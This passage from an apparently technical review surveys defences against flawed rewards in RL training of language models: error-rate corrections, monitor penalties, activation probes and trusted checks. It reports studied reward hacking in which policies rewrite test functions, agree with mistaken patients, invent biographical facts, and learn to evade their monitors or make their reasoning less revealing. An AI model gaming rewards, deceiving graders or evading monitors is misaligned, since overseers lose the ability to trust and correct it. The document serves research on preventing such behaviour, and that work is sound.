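The denominator is J. If FP is 0.10 and FN is 0.20, J is 0.7, an accepted answer scores +1.29 and a rejected one scores −0.14. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 and a wrong one averages 0, as they would with a perfect judge. However, the scores vary more. If both error rates are 0.45, J is 0.1 and the scores become +5.5 and −4.5, so one wrong verdict changes the reward by 10.

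GRPO would cancel this correction if it were applied before normalization. GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's spread, so scores of 1.29 and −0.14 give the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after normalization.

The *forward correction* needs only the judge's false-negative rate (FN). It weights an attempt's update by FN if the judge accepted it and by FN − 1 if the judge rejected it, so an FN of 0.20 gives weights of +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers. For wrong answers, if the judge accepts 10% of them, it is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. The policy therefore improves by moving away from wrong answers.

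Random errors with a positive J already leave the average direction of learning unchanged, so the forward correction's benefit must come from elsewhere. One likely source is the size of the weight on each answer. The forward weight is the verdict minus a fixed amount, 1 − FN, regardless of how the rest of the group did. If a judge mistakenly accepts one of eight wrong answers, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65, while the forward correction gives it +0.2 and each of the others −0.8. This explanation follows from the formulas, and the experiments don't test it separately.

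Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction reached 31.2% with artificial errors, compared with 20.4% without correction. Clean rewards had produced 31.8% in the experiments described earlier. With real checkers the gains were smaller, 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. A similar method by El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics, using error rates measured on answers with trusted labels.

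A developer has to estimate those rates. For a rule-based checker, Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV. Suppose the rules accept 60 answers and reject 200, and TinyV accepts 2 of the 20 rejected answers it rechecks. Then about 20 of the 200 rejected answers are probably right, and the estimated rate is 20 / (60 + 20) = 0.25. This calculation assumes that all 60 accepted answers are right. That is reasonable for rules that accept almost no wrong answers, but not for an LLM judge, which mostly errs by accepting them. For a judge like Tool-R1's, someone would also have to grade a sample of its accepted answers, and keep doing so as the policy changed.

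Fixed error rates also can't describe a judge that consistently errs on certain replies. Suppose the judge always accepts an empty reply and accepts 21% of honest attempts at a hard problem. With the forward weights above, the empty reply gets +0.2 every time, while an honest attempt averages 0.21 × 0.2 − 0.79 × 0.8 = −0.59, so training would still favour the empty reply. Nobody has tested either correction against this kind of flaw. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the reference answers were wrong in ways that matched the model's own mistakes, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

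### Penalties from a separate monitor

A developer can add a second model that looks for cheating and subtracts from the reward when it finds some, instead of improving the judge. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO, usually ten times per setting. Their main task used LeetCode problems and the same reward as Wu and Tang's experiments, 0.5 for code that compiles and 3 for passing the tests. The policy could rewrite the function that ran the tests.

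The study compared three kinds of monitor. The first was a large language model that read the policy's program. The second was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. The third was an idealized monitor that was given the correct verdict but randomly reported the wrong one often enough to make its accuracy exactly 90%, 70% or 50%.

The idealized monitors worked better when they were more accurate. With 90% accuracy and a penalty of 3 per detection, the average reward for an attempt that rewrites the tests falls from 3.5 to 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. When cheating first spread, honest attempts solved about 35% of the problems, so they earned an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55. Subtracting 0.3 for the one in ten that the monitor wrongly flagged leaves 1.25, which is still more than cheating earned.

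With these rewards and a monitor that is equally accurate on both kinds of attempt, honest work pays better when

monitor accuracy > 1 − (share of problems solved honestly) / 2

The monitor has to be right more than 90% of the time at a solve rate of 20%, more than 82.5% at 35%, and more than 75% at 50%, so cheating is easier to suppress on easier problems. Wong and colleagues found that difficulty mattered even without a monitor. All the runs on their hard problems learned to cheat, compared with 60% of the runs on an easier set, where cheating also began about 70 steps later on average.

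The realistic monitors performed worse than the idealized ones. The 70% idealized monitor did at least as well as a probe or a language model with equal or higher accuracy on fixed examples, even though, by the formula above, cheating would still earn more reward against it. Real monitors did worse because their mistakes follow patterns, and the policies learned to cheat in ways their monitor tended to miss. Over training, the main language-model monitor's accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other models that hadn't taken part in the training dropped by 30% to 34% on the same policies' attempts, so replacing the monitor afterwards would recover only part of the loss.

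Choosing a better monitor helped somewhat. Four language models performed about equally as monitors on fixed examples, but the more capable ones were more effective during training. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B. Having the monitor write out its reasoning improved Qwen3's monitoring but made GLM's worse.

Gaming also depends on how the monitor's verdict enters the reward. Heavier and more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating, but they also trained the policy more strongly to satisfy the monitor. At the highest weight, with a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up giving wrong answers that only satisfied the monitor. The gentlest option, *screening*, drops flagged attempts from the update instead of penalizing them. When the monitor was a probe, screening stopped policies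 from shifting their activations to avoid it, though some still cheated in other ways. It brought no benefit when the monitor was a language model.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two tasks closer to Tool-R1's open-ended answers. In one, the policy answered medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis that was right half the time. The reward was 1 for agreeing with a physician and 0.5 for agreeing with a mistaken patient. Always agreeing with the patient therefore earned 0.75 on average, more than making an independent diagnosis would earn unless that diagnosis was right more than three times in four. Half credit for vague answers creates the same incentive. A stronger monitor, a lower threshold for flagging and easier questions reduced unwarranted agreement by 23.2 points, back to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, without reducing accuracy.

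In the other task, writing short biographies, the policy invented facts to earn credit for detail. The improved language-model monitor reduced this by 86.2 points, but the probe reduced it by only 9.

These results concern one small model and loopholes that the researchers knew about in advance. No setting removed all the cheating without reducing performance. Tool-R1 has no monitor, but a monitor could read the policy's code and flag attempts that are padded with empty blocks or submit a guess without searching. It would add at least one model call per attempt and would need calibrating to avoid flagging sensible short attempts.

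A developer must also decide whether a grader may read the policy's reasoning. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalizing a policy for its written reasoning did not eliminate the cheating and made the reasoning less revealing. Withholding the reasoning from the grader avoids penalizing it directly, but they also cite evidence that penalties based only on the final output can have a similar effect. Tool-R1's judge reads only the submitted answer.

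Wu and Tang found a direction in the policy's internal activations that tracked test-rewriting, and they reduced the advantage of attempts that scored high on it. This defence doesn't depend on a grader's reading of the attempt. Gupta and Joshi report that Phi-4-mini's rate of tampering fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems it solved honestly rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Locking the test file had produced an honest-solution rate of 15.2% with much less effort, so file permissions are a better choice than penalties where they can close the loophole.

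### Trusted checks before and during training

Developers often choose a judge by its accuracy on a benchmark, which filters out the worst ones. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But the judge in the collapse that Zhao and colleagues reported would have passed such a test, and the four monitors above looked equal until training began. A more accurate checker can also improve training only slightly. xVerify is far better than a common rule-based checker at classifying fixed answers, but using it as the reward gained only 0.8 points over using the rule-based checker.

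A more informative test would use the policy's own answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives separately on those answers at the start and end of training, and testing any LLM judge with deliberately bogus replies. Exposure audits also measure how often the policy writes such replies. For code, Gupta and Joshi's review gives two examples of repairs made before training. Fixing the 18 weakest test suites in a set of Python problems removed about half of the predicted undeserved reward, and an automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

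A trusted check can also be used during training. In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with a perfect one at some training steps. Using the perfect checker at every tenth step kept policies learning that would otherwise have stalled, though more slowly. Preventing a collapse required it at every second step, and even then the policies kept producing the trigger word. If the trusted check is a person or a much larger model, using it at every second step would still cost about half as much as using it throughout.

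The table shows which kinds of error researchers have tested each defence on. "Fixed" means a test on fixed answers, and "training" means a test in which a policy learned from the reward. An empty cell means none of the studies discussed here tested that combination. The row for judges with tools is empty because the studies of those judges measured accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

| Defence | Random errors | Right answers rejected | Empty replies and trigger words | Flawed open-ended replies | Tests the policy can rewrite |
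|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge retrained on truncated replies | | | Fixed: acceptance fell from 1.1% to 0.1% | | |
| Judge retrained on strings that fooled it | | | Training: no collapses, but new strings still worked | | |
| Written reasoning and five votes | | | Fixed: mixed for a large judge, worse for a small one | | |
| Question hidden from the judge | | | Fixed: large drop in mathematics, less on one general set | | |
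| Verdict without written reasoning | | | Training: no gaming in one run | | |
| Judge trained to reason | | | | Training: policies fooled the gold judge too | |
| Judge with code or search | | | | | |
| Correction for error rates | Training: recovered most of the loss | Training: small gains with real checkers | | | |
| Second check on rejected answers | | Training: gain of 2.6 points | | | |
| Penalty from a monitor | | | | Training: large drops with a strong monitor | Training: less cheating, but policies evaded real monitors |
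| Reduced advantage based on activations | | | | | Training: tampering fell from 99.9% to 24.9% |
| Perfect checker on some steps | | | Training: prevented collapse at every second step | | |
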